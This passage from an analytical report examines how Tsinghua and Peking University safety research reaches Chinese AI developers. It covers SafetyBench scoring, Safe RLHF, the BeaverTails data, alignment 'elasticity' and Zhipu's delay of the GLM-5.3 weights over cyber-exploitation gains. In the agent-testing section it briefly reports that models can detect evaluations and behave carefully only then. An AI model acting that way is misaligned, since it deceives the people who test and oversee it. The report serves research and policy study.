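If the two models differed in this way on 6% of the 11,435 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.45 points, and chance could not easily explain Kimi K2's lead. If they differed on 15%, the margin would be 0.71 points, and the lead could be luck. Zhipu did not publish the answers to individual questions, so $d$ is unknown.

The scores suggest that Zhipu used far fewer than 11,435 questions. Of the 49 category scores it reported for seven models, 47 are multiples of a third of a point, as they would be with 300 questions per category. Each model's average is also the plain mean of its seven category scores. SafetyBench includes a Chinese subset of this size, 2,100 questions, from which its makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords. Team GLM used this subset for GLM-4 in 2024, and Zhipu very probably used it again, though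 *GLM-4.5* mentions only the full benchmark.

With 2,100 questions, the margin of error on GLM-4.5's score grows to about 1.3 points, and Kimi K2's lead is 13 answers. That lead could still be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that both models answered the same questions. Their category scores are far enough apart that they must have differed on at least 57 questions. If they differed on exactly 57, and each was equally likely to favour either model, one of them would lead by 13 or more about one time in ten. If they differed on more than 57, such a lead would occur more often. GLM-4.5 leads GPT-4.1 by about three answers.

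A developer can learn little from these averages about which of the three models is safer, but larger gaps are more informative. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 83.5, five points below the company's V3, and a difference of that size would be a good reason to check whether training a model to reason had weakened its judgement about harm.

In the offensiveness category, GLM-4.5 scored 83.0 and Kimi K2 scored 90.3, a difference of 22 answers out of 300. Five of the six other models did better than GLM-4.5. Yet when Zhipu discusses the results, it covers every category except offensiveness. It says unfairness and bias need work, which is partly reasonable because GLM-4.5 got its lowest score there, 77.4. But every model did badly on bias, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GLM-4.5.

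In the safety evaluation, Zhipu comes closest to saying that a result affected anything when it calls bias "an area of ongoing focus for our development efforts". It mentions no retraining or delay. The GLM-4.5 case therefore clearly reaches the second level of influence, the use of a university tool, but there is no public evidence that the test had any further influence.

Zhipu wrote in the same report that a trained model may overfit fixed benchmarks, so that high scores stop reflecting how people experience the model. It therefore had a person score answers to 660 real-world prompts and had experts work through 52 programming tasks with the model. It also collected 100 phrases that translation software often gets wrong. Zhipu describes no comparable effort for safety, where it relied on a public test that was almost two years old.

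### Choosing a safe answer and acting safely

Zhipu built GLM-4.5 largely as an agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to complete a task. The report's subtitle begins with "Agentic", and the model ranked second on the agent benchmarks Zhipu chose. A multiple-choice exam is a poor test of such a model's safety.

A model taking a multiple-choice test only has to recognise the safe answer among the options, but an agent has to work out the safe action itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and it finds a folder of old contracts that nobody has opened for a year. The agent may be able to answer a test question correctly about whether it is wrong to delete other people's records without asking. To act on that, it must notice that the folder belongs to someone else while working on another task, then stop and ask. It might also do harm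 through a series of steps that each look innocent.

Huang's group at Tsinghua built a safety test that records what models do with tools as well as what they write. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,000 test cases and 349 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as sending email or managing files. None of the 16 models tested behaved safely in more than 60% of cases, and adding safety instructions to the prompt did not solve the problem.

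This 60% is not directly comparable with the 90% that models get on SafetyBench, because the tests cover different models and risks. But a developer can learn far more from a test on which every model does badly than from one on which every model scores about 90%.

*Agent-SafetyBench* lists Huang, Wang Hongning and Yida Lu among its authors. *GLM-4.5* lists Huang and Wang as advisers and Lu as a contributor. The benchmark had been public for about seven months when Zhipu released the model, but Zhipu's safety evaluation used only SafetyBench, and the report's references do not include the agent test. Zhipu may have run it privately. If it did not, the team included people with the right knowledge, and that knowledge still did not shape the published safety testing of a model designed for agents. That would be quite strong evidence against the idea that close contact is enough for academic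 safety research to reach a product.

There are innocent explanations for using SafetyBench to test an agent, although they don't make it a better test. A developer preparing a launch has limited time, and simulated tools take more work to set up than a list of questions. Developers also tend to repeat the tests from previous reports so that readers can compare versions.

One weakness of agent tests is that the model may realize a simulated office isn't real. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that models including Kimi K2.6 can tell when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves carefully only when it detects a test would get a misleadingly good score. Multiple-choice exams don't solve this problem, because they are also easy to recognize as tests.

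### When Tsinghua grades a Tsinghua firm

Tsinghua's stake in Zhipu creates a conflict of interest when the university's researchers grade GLM. With SafetyBench the conflict is also personal, because Tang owns shares in Zhipu and Huang has sold it a company. In its safety evaluation, Zhipu calls SafetyBench "comprehensive" and cites the paper, but does not mention that two of the report's advisers helped write it. Readers can find this out only by comparing the names listed in the report and the paper.

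The SafetyBench results don't look rigged. GLM-4.5 scored below both Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the test, which the model's own advisers helped write, and Zhipu published the scores anyway. SafetyBench also appeared in 2023, long before GLM-4.5 existed, so its questions could not have been designed around that model's strengths.

Both the questions and the weights are public, so outsiders can download GLM-4.5, put the same questions to it and check the score. This is an advantage over a private audit, where readers have to trust the auditor. Zhipu also released an evaluation toolkit so that others could reproduce its benchmark results.

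Rerunning the test can reveal a false score, but it does not address who chose the test. The more important decision was to rely on a multiple-choice exam on which most leading models score about 90. Zhipu's report also did not specify which subset of questions it used, so someone who reran all 11,435 could get a different score even if Zhipu reported its own accurately. A public test also becomes less useful over time as its questions, or close copies of them, enter training data.

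A better safeguard would be for Zhipu to publish results on tests written by people with no stake in the company, alongside its results on Tsinghua's tests. Moonshot's use of Promptfoo shows this is practical. Disclosure would also help. A single sentence saying that two advisers had helped write the benchmark would have let readers judge for themselves.

The conflict does not make Tsinghua's safety research less useful to others. Huang's group has released a collection of 100,000 Chinese safety prompts, a package of attacks, defences and tests called AISafetyLab, and ShieldLM, a model that judges whether another model's answer is safe and explains why. A developer could use ShieldLM to screen answers before users see them, which would contribute more directly to safety than a score in a report. *GLM-4.5* does not cite any of these tools, and *Kimi K2* does not credit them in its safety evaluation.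 Zhipu and Moonshot could use them without saying so, and the licences of most open tools would not require them to disclose it.

### Mooncake and the search for a safety equivalent

Joint research between Tsinghua and Moonshot has changed Kimi in at least one clear case, but that case concerns speed and cost rather than safety. *Mooncake* (2025), by Qin, Li, He and colleagues at Moonshot and Tsinghua, describes the system of the same name that runs Kimi for its users. The paper won a best paper award at FAST, a leading conference on data storage, and its first author, Ruoyu Qin, belonged to both institutions.

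Mooncake reduces wasted computing power. When a chatbot reads a prompt, it calculates a set of intermediate values for every word or part of a word, which it then uses to write the reply. Many prompts begin with the same text, as when a user asks ten questions about one long document. A simple system would process the document ten times, but Mooncake saves the values from the first reading and reuses them. It stores them in ordinary memory and on disks that would otherwise sit partly idle in the same machines as the expensive AI chips. It also uses separate groups of machines for reading prompts and writing replies, so that one very long prompt does not delay everyone else's answers.

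Moonshot ran Mooncake on thousands of machines and processed more than 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day with it. Compared with the company's previous system, Mooncake let Kimi handle 115% more requests on one type of Nvidia chip and 107% more on another. The paper names the university researchers involved, so together with these figures it is strong evidence that they influenced Moonshot's systems, though it does not show whether Moonshot's engineers would have built something similar alone.

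Zhipu is a similar case. It trained GLM-4.5 with Slime, a reinforcement learning framework, and published the code under the online account of THUDM, Tang's research group at Tsinghua. It is difficult to tell the university's software from the company's, and nobody seems to have tried hard to separate the two in engineering work.

There is no known safety equivalent, meaning a paper or model report in which Tsinghua researchers and one of the firms describe a safeguard, state that GLM or Kimi uses it, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. SafetyBench has Tsinghua authors and appears in Zhipu's reports, but it measures a model without changing it. The red-team work on GLM-4 changed the model, but the report does not attribute that work to anyone at Tsinghua. Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training had a measured effect, but no academic is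 known to have contributed to it.

The closest match is a security framework that researchers at Tsinghua and Ant Group, the Chinese payments firm, published for OpenClaw, an agent program that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The framework has five layers and covers the agent's whole life cycle, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Tsinghua academics can therefore publish safety work with a large company, which makes the lack of a similar paper with Zhipu or Moonshot more noticeable.

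Safety work may be harder to see because a company that explains exactly how it blocks dangerous requests also helps people get around the block. Describing a faster storage system like Mooncake puts no one in danger, but Moonshot had a commercial reason to keep it secret. Mooncake gave the company a large cost advantage, and it still told competitors how to copy it. Companies could also publish a safeguard's effect without the details, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, and name any academics who worked on it.

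Money is probably a better explanation. A system that serves twice as many requests with the same chips pays for itself almost immediately, and engineers can prove within days that it works. The benefit of a safeguard is often an accident that does not happen, which does not appear in a firm's accounts. A professor can therefore persuade a firm to adopt cheaper computing more easily than a stricter agent test, which takes time and money and whose result might delay the firm's next launch.

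## Peking University's alignment work and its use by Chinese developers

Safe RLHF, the best-known method from Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, trains a model to behave more safely, while SafetyBench and the agent test from Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua measure how safely a model behaves. If a developer adopted Safe RLHF, academics would be shaping the product itself, which is the third level of influence. Yang's group has published its code and data, and one biography credits Yang with a leading role in aligning three Chinese models, none of which belongs to Zhipu or Moonshot.

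### How Safe RLHF works

In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two answers is better, and this is hard when a user wants something dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer explains in detail, and the other refuses and warns of the legal risks. The explanation does more of what the user asked, but the refusal does less harm. Annotators who must pick one have to decide how much each quality matters, and they won't all decide the same way.

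In Safe RLHF, annotators first check each answer against 14 kinds of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harm. The developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward $R(y,x)$ rises with helpfulness and the cost $C(y,x)$ rises with harm. The cost model also learns from the safety labels to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

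Ideally, no answer would ever cost more than zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training prompts and the model's answers to them. The developer chooses $d$, and the average cost must then stay at or below $-d$. (Some later papers, such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), use $d$ for the limit itself, which reverses the sign.)

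To train under this limit, the group uses a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning a limit into a penalty. Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the average cost plus $d$, so that $J_C$ is positive whenever the model is over the limit. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \left[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a price: it sets how much helpfulness the model should give up to avoid a unit of harm. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and adjusting the price by the rule

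$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

where $k$ counts the updates and $\alpha$ sets how fast the price moves. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero.

Suppose the limit is −3, so $d = 3$, and the model's recent answers have an average cost of −1. Then $J_C = -1 + 3 = 2$, and the model is over the limit. If $\lambda$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.04, the new value of $\ln\lambda$ is $0.693 + 0.04 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.853$, so $\lambda$ rises to about 2.35. The method divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so cost now gets about 70% of the weight, up from 67%. If the average cost had been −4, $J_C$ would have been −1 and $\lambda$ would have fallen to about 1.85, giving helpfulness more weight. The developer still has to choose the limit, but doesn't have to guess the right balance in advance.

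A model can meet a limit on its average harm score and still give harmful answers. If nine answers score −5 each and a tenth scores +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though the tenth answer is clearly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit.

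Other researchers have since proposed repairs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires a high probability of staying within the limit and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer, without changing the trained model. Academics are still working on Safe RLHF three years after it appeared, but their work does not show that developers use it.

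### The original experiment

In 2023, Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that could follow instructions but gave harmful and harmless answers in roughly equal numbers. The group put it through three rounds of labelling and training, and from the second round researchers also attacked the latest version to find new dangerous prompts.

The share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the group's evaluation prompts. The model's Elo rating, based on human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would beat the original model about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

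The group also tested whether its two main ideas accounted for the results. It first replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed weight on cost. None of the seven weights it tried, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and safety as well. It then asked annotators for one overall judgement, as in ordinary RLHF. They agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. A model trained on the overall judgements became more helpful but improved much less on safety.

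This is the kind of before-and-after evidence the third level requires, except that no company sold the model. Alpaca-7B also had unusually large room for improvement. The evaluation set included a tenth of the red team's prompts, held back from training, so it resembled the training data more than an unfamiliar attacker's requests would. The group trained the model only on single exchanges, although an attacker can spread a dangerous request over several turns.

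### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

Few companies will pay for hundreds of thousands of safety labels if they can download them. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describe the Peking University group's two main preference datasets.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 99,734, with 333,963 safety labels | 265,000 |
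| Comparisons between answers | 361,903 each for helpfulness and harm | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | Three |
| Annotators | More than 70 people | More than 28 people, working with AI |

Several people labelled each answer in BeaverTails, so it has more than three times as many labels as answers. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so a developer that trains on these rankings is using quite noisy data. The annotators worked in English, and the group acknowledges that they had similar cultural backgrounds.

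PKU-SafeRLHF adds a rating of how severe the harm would be. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and needs a professional or government response. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. The scale is based partly on the policy that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, uses to manage the risks of more capable models.

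The newer data also worked better in the group's tests. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a model based on Llama 2 gave less harmful answers than before in 94.0% of comparisons, against 63.8% after training on BeaverTails. The difference was much smaller for a model based on the original LLaMA (86.5% against 83.7%).

Both datasets mix content safety with misuse. The 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF start with endangering national security and include disrupting public order alongside cybercrime, drugs and human trafficking. None covers a model that works against its operators, so a developer could train on all of this data and make no progress on preventing loss of control.

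### Why alignment may not last

The group's later work casts doubt on whether such training lasts. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) presents evidence that aligned models tend to revert towards their earlier behaviour after further training. The group calls this elasticity.

The explanation comes from data compression. A language model stores the patterns in its training data in far less space than the data would take. Further training disturbs those patterns, especially the ones learned from smaller datasets. A developer may train a model on trillions of words and then align it with a few hundred thousand examples. If the original data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, then in the simplest version of the theory, further training would disturb what the model learned in alignment about 10,000 times as much as what it learned from the original data. The model would lose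 much of its training to refuse requests but keep most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It distinguishes resistance, meaning that a model is hard to align in the first place, from rebound, meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. In the Peking University experiments, removing a model's alignment through training was easier than instilling it, and larger models rebounded more strongly.

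The theory depends on an assumption about how the training data are distributed, and the group lacked the resources to test elasticity throughout a model's entire training. It also left the exact relationship between elasticity and model size to later work, so the result may not apply directly to a model with trillions of parameters.

If elasticity does hold, it matters a great deal for Zhipu and Moonshot, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A hospital that fine-tuned GLM on medical records might unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and the safety score in Zhipu's model report would no longer describe the hospital's version. Elasticity is also a reason to remove dangerous material from the training data, since the model would then have less to revert to. Moonshot did something like this with K3.1 Pro's cybersecurity data, though the elasticity research may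 not have influenced that decision.

Other recent work fills gaps in the original method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that read images. *SafeMT*, a 2026 paper listed on Yaodong Yang's ACL Anthology page, covers safety in longer conversations with such models, which the 2023 experiment left out. Another 2026 paper reports that training models on negotiations between cultural viewpoints reduced their measured cultural distance by up to 95.53%.

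### Did the group lead alignment for three Chinese models?

A Berggruen Institute biography of Yaodong Yang, from his time as a fellow there, credits him with "the leadership role" in alignment and open-source work on Baichuan 2, Pengcheng's 33-billion-parameter model and Hong Kong's HKGAI models. Ji Jiaming, the first-listed author of both datasets, says only that he contributed to models from all three developers. The developers' own documents support some of these claims.

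| | Baichuan 2 | HKGAI-V1 | Pengcheng 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Baichuan, a Beijing company | A Hong Kong research centre | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen |
| Authors of the developer's report | 55, seven of them from Peking University | Four, all based in Hong Kong | Unclear |
| Alignment method | RLHF with one combined reward model | RLHF with two of the group's other methods | Unclear |
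| Measured change | Less harm, with helpfulness almost unchanged | Higher safety scores than DeepSeek-R1 | Unclear |

The evidence of direct involvement is strongest for Baichuan 2. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) identifies seven of its authors as Peking University researchers, including Yang Yaodong, and six of the seven had also co-written BeaverTails. (The Yang listed first is Aiyuan Yang, a different person.) But the paper lists its authors alphabetically without describing their duties, and the contact address belongs to Baichuan, so the Peking University group took part but may not have led the work.

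Baichuan trained one reward model on helpfulness and harmlessness together, then used standard reinforcement learning. The group had argued against combining the two, and the central idea of Safe RLHF is to model them separately. The group's members knew of this alternative, since they had opened the Safe RLHF code repository four months before Baichuan's report. Baichuan may have decided against a separate cost model because it needs more labels and computing.

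Baichuan still put considerable effort into safety. Ten security specialists guided 50 contract annotators, who produced 200,000 attack prompts. The company's chart of the model before and after safety training shows that harm fell substantially and helpfulness changed little. University researchers were on the team, so they had some part in changing a commercial developer's model. But the change reflects everything the company did, and the academics' share can't be separated from the rest.

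BeaverTails inspired Baichuan to build its own safety test of 70,000 prompts in seven categories. The larger Baichuan 2 chat model scored 97.50% on it, against 93.01% for ChatGLM 2-6B, an early Zhipu model. About four-fifths of that lead came from "sensitive topics", where Baichuan scored 87.10% and Zhipu 61.80%. In the other six categories, Baichuan averaged about 99% and Zhipu about 98%. Sensitive topics very probably include politics, so Baichuan's advantage was largely in content safety.

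The collaboration may not have lasted. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), which the company published a year later, lists none of the seven researchers as an author.

By contrast, the HKGAI-V1 model shows clearer use of the group's methods but less sign of its members' involvement. The model has 685 billion parameters and builds on DeepSeek's architecture. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Annual Report 2024-2025* names the university's provost, Guo Yike, and his colleague Xue Wei as the model's leaders. *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists only authors who work at the university or at the research centre it leads.

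HKGAI's developers relied on Aligner, a method that Peking University credits to Yang's team. Local annotators first corrected a model's answers to questions written for Hong Kong. The developers trained a second model on these corrections and used it to correct many more answers. They then paired each original answer with its corrected version as preference data for RLHF. HKGAI also used written criticism of answers as a training signal, an approach from Align-Anything, another of the Peking group's projects.

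Han and colleagues compared HKGAI-V1 with DeepSeek-R1 on 2,508 prompts about 14 general risks and 15 specific to Hong Kong. HKGAI-V1 scored 88.95 for harmlessness and R1 scored 70.41, while their general knowledge was almost equal. HKGAI-V1 also scored 68.06 to R1's 30.12 on the Flames benchmark, but Han and colleagues attribute that gain to its search tools. HKGAI had added local data, search and policy rules as well as Aligner, so these results do not isolate the effect of the university's methods.

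People at the two universities evidently know each other well. Ji has been a visiting scholar under Guo, and the ACL Anthology's *Yaodong Yang* lists a 2025 paper that Yang wrote with Guo, Xue and two others who co-wrote the HKGAI-V1 report or collaborated closely on it. Yang quite plausibly advised on alignment, but HKUST says its own professors led the work on the model.

Hong Kong's government has made a much bigger claim for the model. Yau reports in *Hong Kong’s DeepSeek-powered AI tool ranks first in world for safety* that the city's innovation minister, Sun Dong, cited an undisclosed report that ranked the model first in the world for safety. Without the report, outsiders can't tell which models it compared or how it defined safety.

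The Pengcheng claim is the hardest to check. *PengCheng.Mind*, Peng Cheng Laboratory's code page for its language models, lists versions with 7 billion and 200 billion parameters but none with 33 billion. Gao (2020) listed affiliations with both the laboratory and the university in *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*. That link makes contact between the two plausible, but does not show who aligned the 33-billion-parameter model or how its behaviour changed.

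None of these models is at the frontier in late 2026. Baichuan 2 was already well behind it in 2023, when its larger version scored 59.17 on a general knowledge test and GPT-4 scored 83.93. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters as that version of Baichuan 2, and more than ten times as many as Pengcheng's 200-billion-parameter model. HKGAI-V1's general ability comes from DeepSeek. The group's best-documented influence has been on developers that needed outside help with alignment, which a firm with Zhipu's or Moonshot's resources may need less.

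HKGAI-V1 shows one advantage of open weights. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, academics and a public research centre could produce a version with different safety behaviour without persuading DeepSeek to change its own model, which stayed the same.

### Citations, downloads and use in training

A citation shows that someone knew of the research, or at least wanted to acknowledge it. Baichuan's reference to BeaverTails is more informative than most because the company explained that the dataset had inspired its test. Han and colleagues described how they used Aligner in training. A similar passage in a GLM or Kimi report would be strong evidence that the group's work had reached a frontier developer.

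Download figures are much weaker evidence. PKU-Alignment's *Towards Safety Alignment of Text2Video Generation*, an earlier snapshot of the group's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed 157,000 downloads of the main PKU-SafeRLHF file. PKU-Alignment's *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) listed 6,570, although the file had roughly doubled in size. The number can fall because Hugging Face displays recent downloads, not a running total. It also does not show who downloaded the file or how much they used it, since one laboratory's automated script could fetch it thousands of times and a company could train on a single download for a year.

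PKU-Alignment's code for Safe RLHF is also popular. It has about 1,600 stars, which work like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and users have made 133 copies to modify. These users might be students, other academics or engineers at Alibaba.

Licences make some uses of this work more likely than others. The Safe RLHF code has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, which allows commercial use. The BeaverTails licence prohibits it, an odd restriction for data meant to make deployed models safer. Zhipu could therefore adopt the algorithm freely, but would need permission to train a commercial GLM on the dataset. A company that did so without permission would have good reason not to disclose it.

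Citations and download counts cannot show whether Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba trained on the group's data. The published safety evaluations of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 used SafetyBench and Promptfoo, but a developer can test with one group's tools and train with another's. A firm could also read the Safe RLHF paper, write its own code and collect its own labels, in which case the university would have influenced the model but download counts would not reflect it.

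### DeepSeek-R1 and answers that never end

University researchers can also influence a developer by finding a fault in its product. Researchers at Peking University found that some inputs made DeepSeek-R1 generate text without stopping. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

The harm is mostly to the service. Every extra word takes computing time, so an attacker who sent many such inputs could slow the model for other users or raise the operator's bill. Operators can reduce the damage by capping the length of an answer, but a low cap would also cut off answers to difficult problems that need long reasoning.

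An independent study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), found that R1 tends to keep returning to ideas it has already explored. This habit is milder than never stopping, and the study did not test the Peking University inputs, but a model that often revisits the same ideas seems more likely to get stuck repeating them.

A forum post, *DeepSeek官方刚在X上分享了DeepSeek-R1最佳实践*, reproduces DeepSeek's advice to set R1's temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". The advice is addressed to everyone who runs or benchmarks the model, and DeepSeek could have written it after its own tests or customer complaints, so it is weak evidence of a response to Peking University. A changelog that credited the researchers, or a fix for the particular inputs they had reported, would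 be much better evidence.

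## Two release decisions in 2026: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Zhipu and Moonshot each launched a flagship model in the summer of 2026 and published its weights later. Only Zhipu is known to have given safety as the reason for the wait. Its GLM-5.3 had become better at attacking software than the company expected, so Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks to run extra tests. Tsinghua researchers had been using Zhipu's models to look for software flaws that summer, so the delay is the most promising public case of university influence at the fourth level, a changed decision about release.

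### Tang Jie's July letter

Five weeks before the launch, Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in a letter that "extreme safety governance" would be one of the company's four priorities. The letter, dated 11 July and headed "The giant wave has arrived" (巨浪已来), announced a plan called Touch High. Zhipu would spend two years on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work) and would not chase quick profits from applications. The other three priorities were tasks that take months or years, agents that work together without supervision, and models that train themselves.

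According to 每日经济新闻's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), Tang particularly stressed the last of these. He planned to commit resources on the scale of ten billion (百亿级) to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions. If he meant yuan, that is about $1.5 billion, a large commitment for a company that raised $5 billion in September. But "resources" could include computers that Zhipu would have bought anyway, and press accounts of the letter don't mention a laboratory to do the work or a test that models must pass before release.

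English-language outlets translate the fourth priority differently because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. TechNode uses "safety governance". The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* uses "security governance" and describes it as constraints that grow with a model's capabilities. Interpretability mainly addresses loss of control, since it might show that a model is hiding something from its operators. It does much less to stop a criminal from using an obedient model to break into a bank, which is the kind of danger that led to the August delay.

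Tang also wanted future models to be better at finding flaws in computer systems automatically, the skill that later caused the trouble. *股价暴跌后，智谱老板唐杰发内部信* (杨, 2026) reports that he gave this as one example of a long task for them.

Investors were also an obvious audience for the letter. Zhipu's shares had fallen by more than 19% the day before, and a first batch of restricted shares, 5.76% of the total, had just become free to sell. *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (2026), a commentary carried by 钛媒体, treats the letter as a typical message to the capital market. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu closed almost flat on the next trading day, while its rival MiniMax lost 17%. Still, nervous shareholders would not obviously have asked for interpretability research, so its prominence in the letter is modest evidence that Tang himself cares about it.

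### A model that became better at attacking software than planned

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on particular tasks. Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded post-training. The card gives results on three tests of hacking skill.

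| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known bugs in real software | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn bugs in a browser component into control over it | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack tasks as possible in two hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 216 |

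GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym attracted most of the headlines, but it amounts to about 14 of the test's 1,507 tasks and could be due to chance. A higher score can't have surprised Zhipu either, because GLM-5 had scored 43.2% on CyberGym's public leaderboard and GLM-5.1 68.7%, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian IT company noze. The jump came in exploitation, the harder work of turning a flaw into a usable attack. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and completed over three times as many ExploitGym tasks, though OpenAI's model was still far ahead on both.

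(Zhipu adjusted the ExploitGym time limit for the speed at which each model writes. Kimi K3 writes about a third as fast as GLM-5.3, so part of the gap between them reflects speed. With six hours, K3 completed 70 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130.)

GLM-5.3's new skill was only partly "emergent", as Zhipu called it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments. In the most convincing account, DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them, which Zhipu had not planned. The two skills are close enough that someone might have predicted this. A safety researcher with a say over training could have raised the possibility weeks before anyone had to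 decide whether to release the weights, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

Zhipu said it would use the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reports that only selected security partners would have access to the model in the meantime, but DeepLearning.AI listed subscription and API prices for it, and noze described using it through the API on 18 August. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* probably explains why these accounts differ. Ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 on Zhipu's servers, but the company reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

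An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Zhipu's delay made this a staged release in the full sense, but it didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. While the flagship's weights were still on hold, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with the flagship's 753 billion. DeepLearning.AI gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is hard to say how much its release weakened the precaution.

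### What the Tsinghua and Nankai researchers did

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and from Nankai University in Tianjin among Zhipu's "red-teaming" partners, alongside security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The partners together found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

*不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) describes red-team tests of real code, which began with GLM-5.2 and covered operating systems, browser engines and internet protocols. These tests used the model to look for bugs in software. They did not test the model itself, for example by checking whether it refuses harmful requests, so they are not evidence that academics tested GLM-5.3's safety before release.

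Zhipu's launch announcement links to a public register of the findings, which noze read four days later. It credits each finding to whoever submitted it:

| Submitter | Findings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Clouditera Security, a company | 1,364 | 56% |
| NASP laboratory, Tsinghua University | 325 | 13% |
| AOSP laboratory, Nankai University | 212 | 9% |
| nsfocus, a company | 205 | 8% |
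| All others | 330 | 14% |

In finding bugs, the researchers also learned something about what GLM can do. If a Tsinghua team had reported to Zhipu in July that the model was now writing working attacks as well as spotting flaws, the company would have had a reason to pause before publishing the weights. No account of the launch mentions such a report, and there is no public evidence that either laboratory tested the model's safeguards or advised on its release.

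The public record does establish the first level of influence, contact with the firm. In this project, Zhipu may have helped the academics more than they helped Zhipu, since its models gave them a new tool for their own research.

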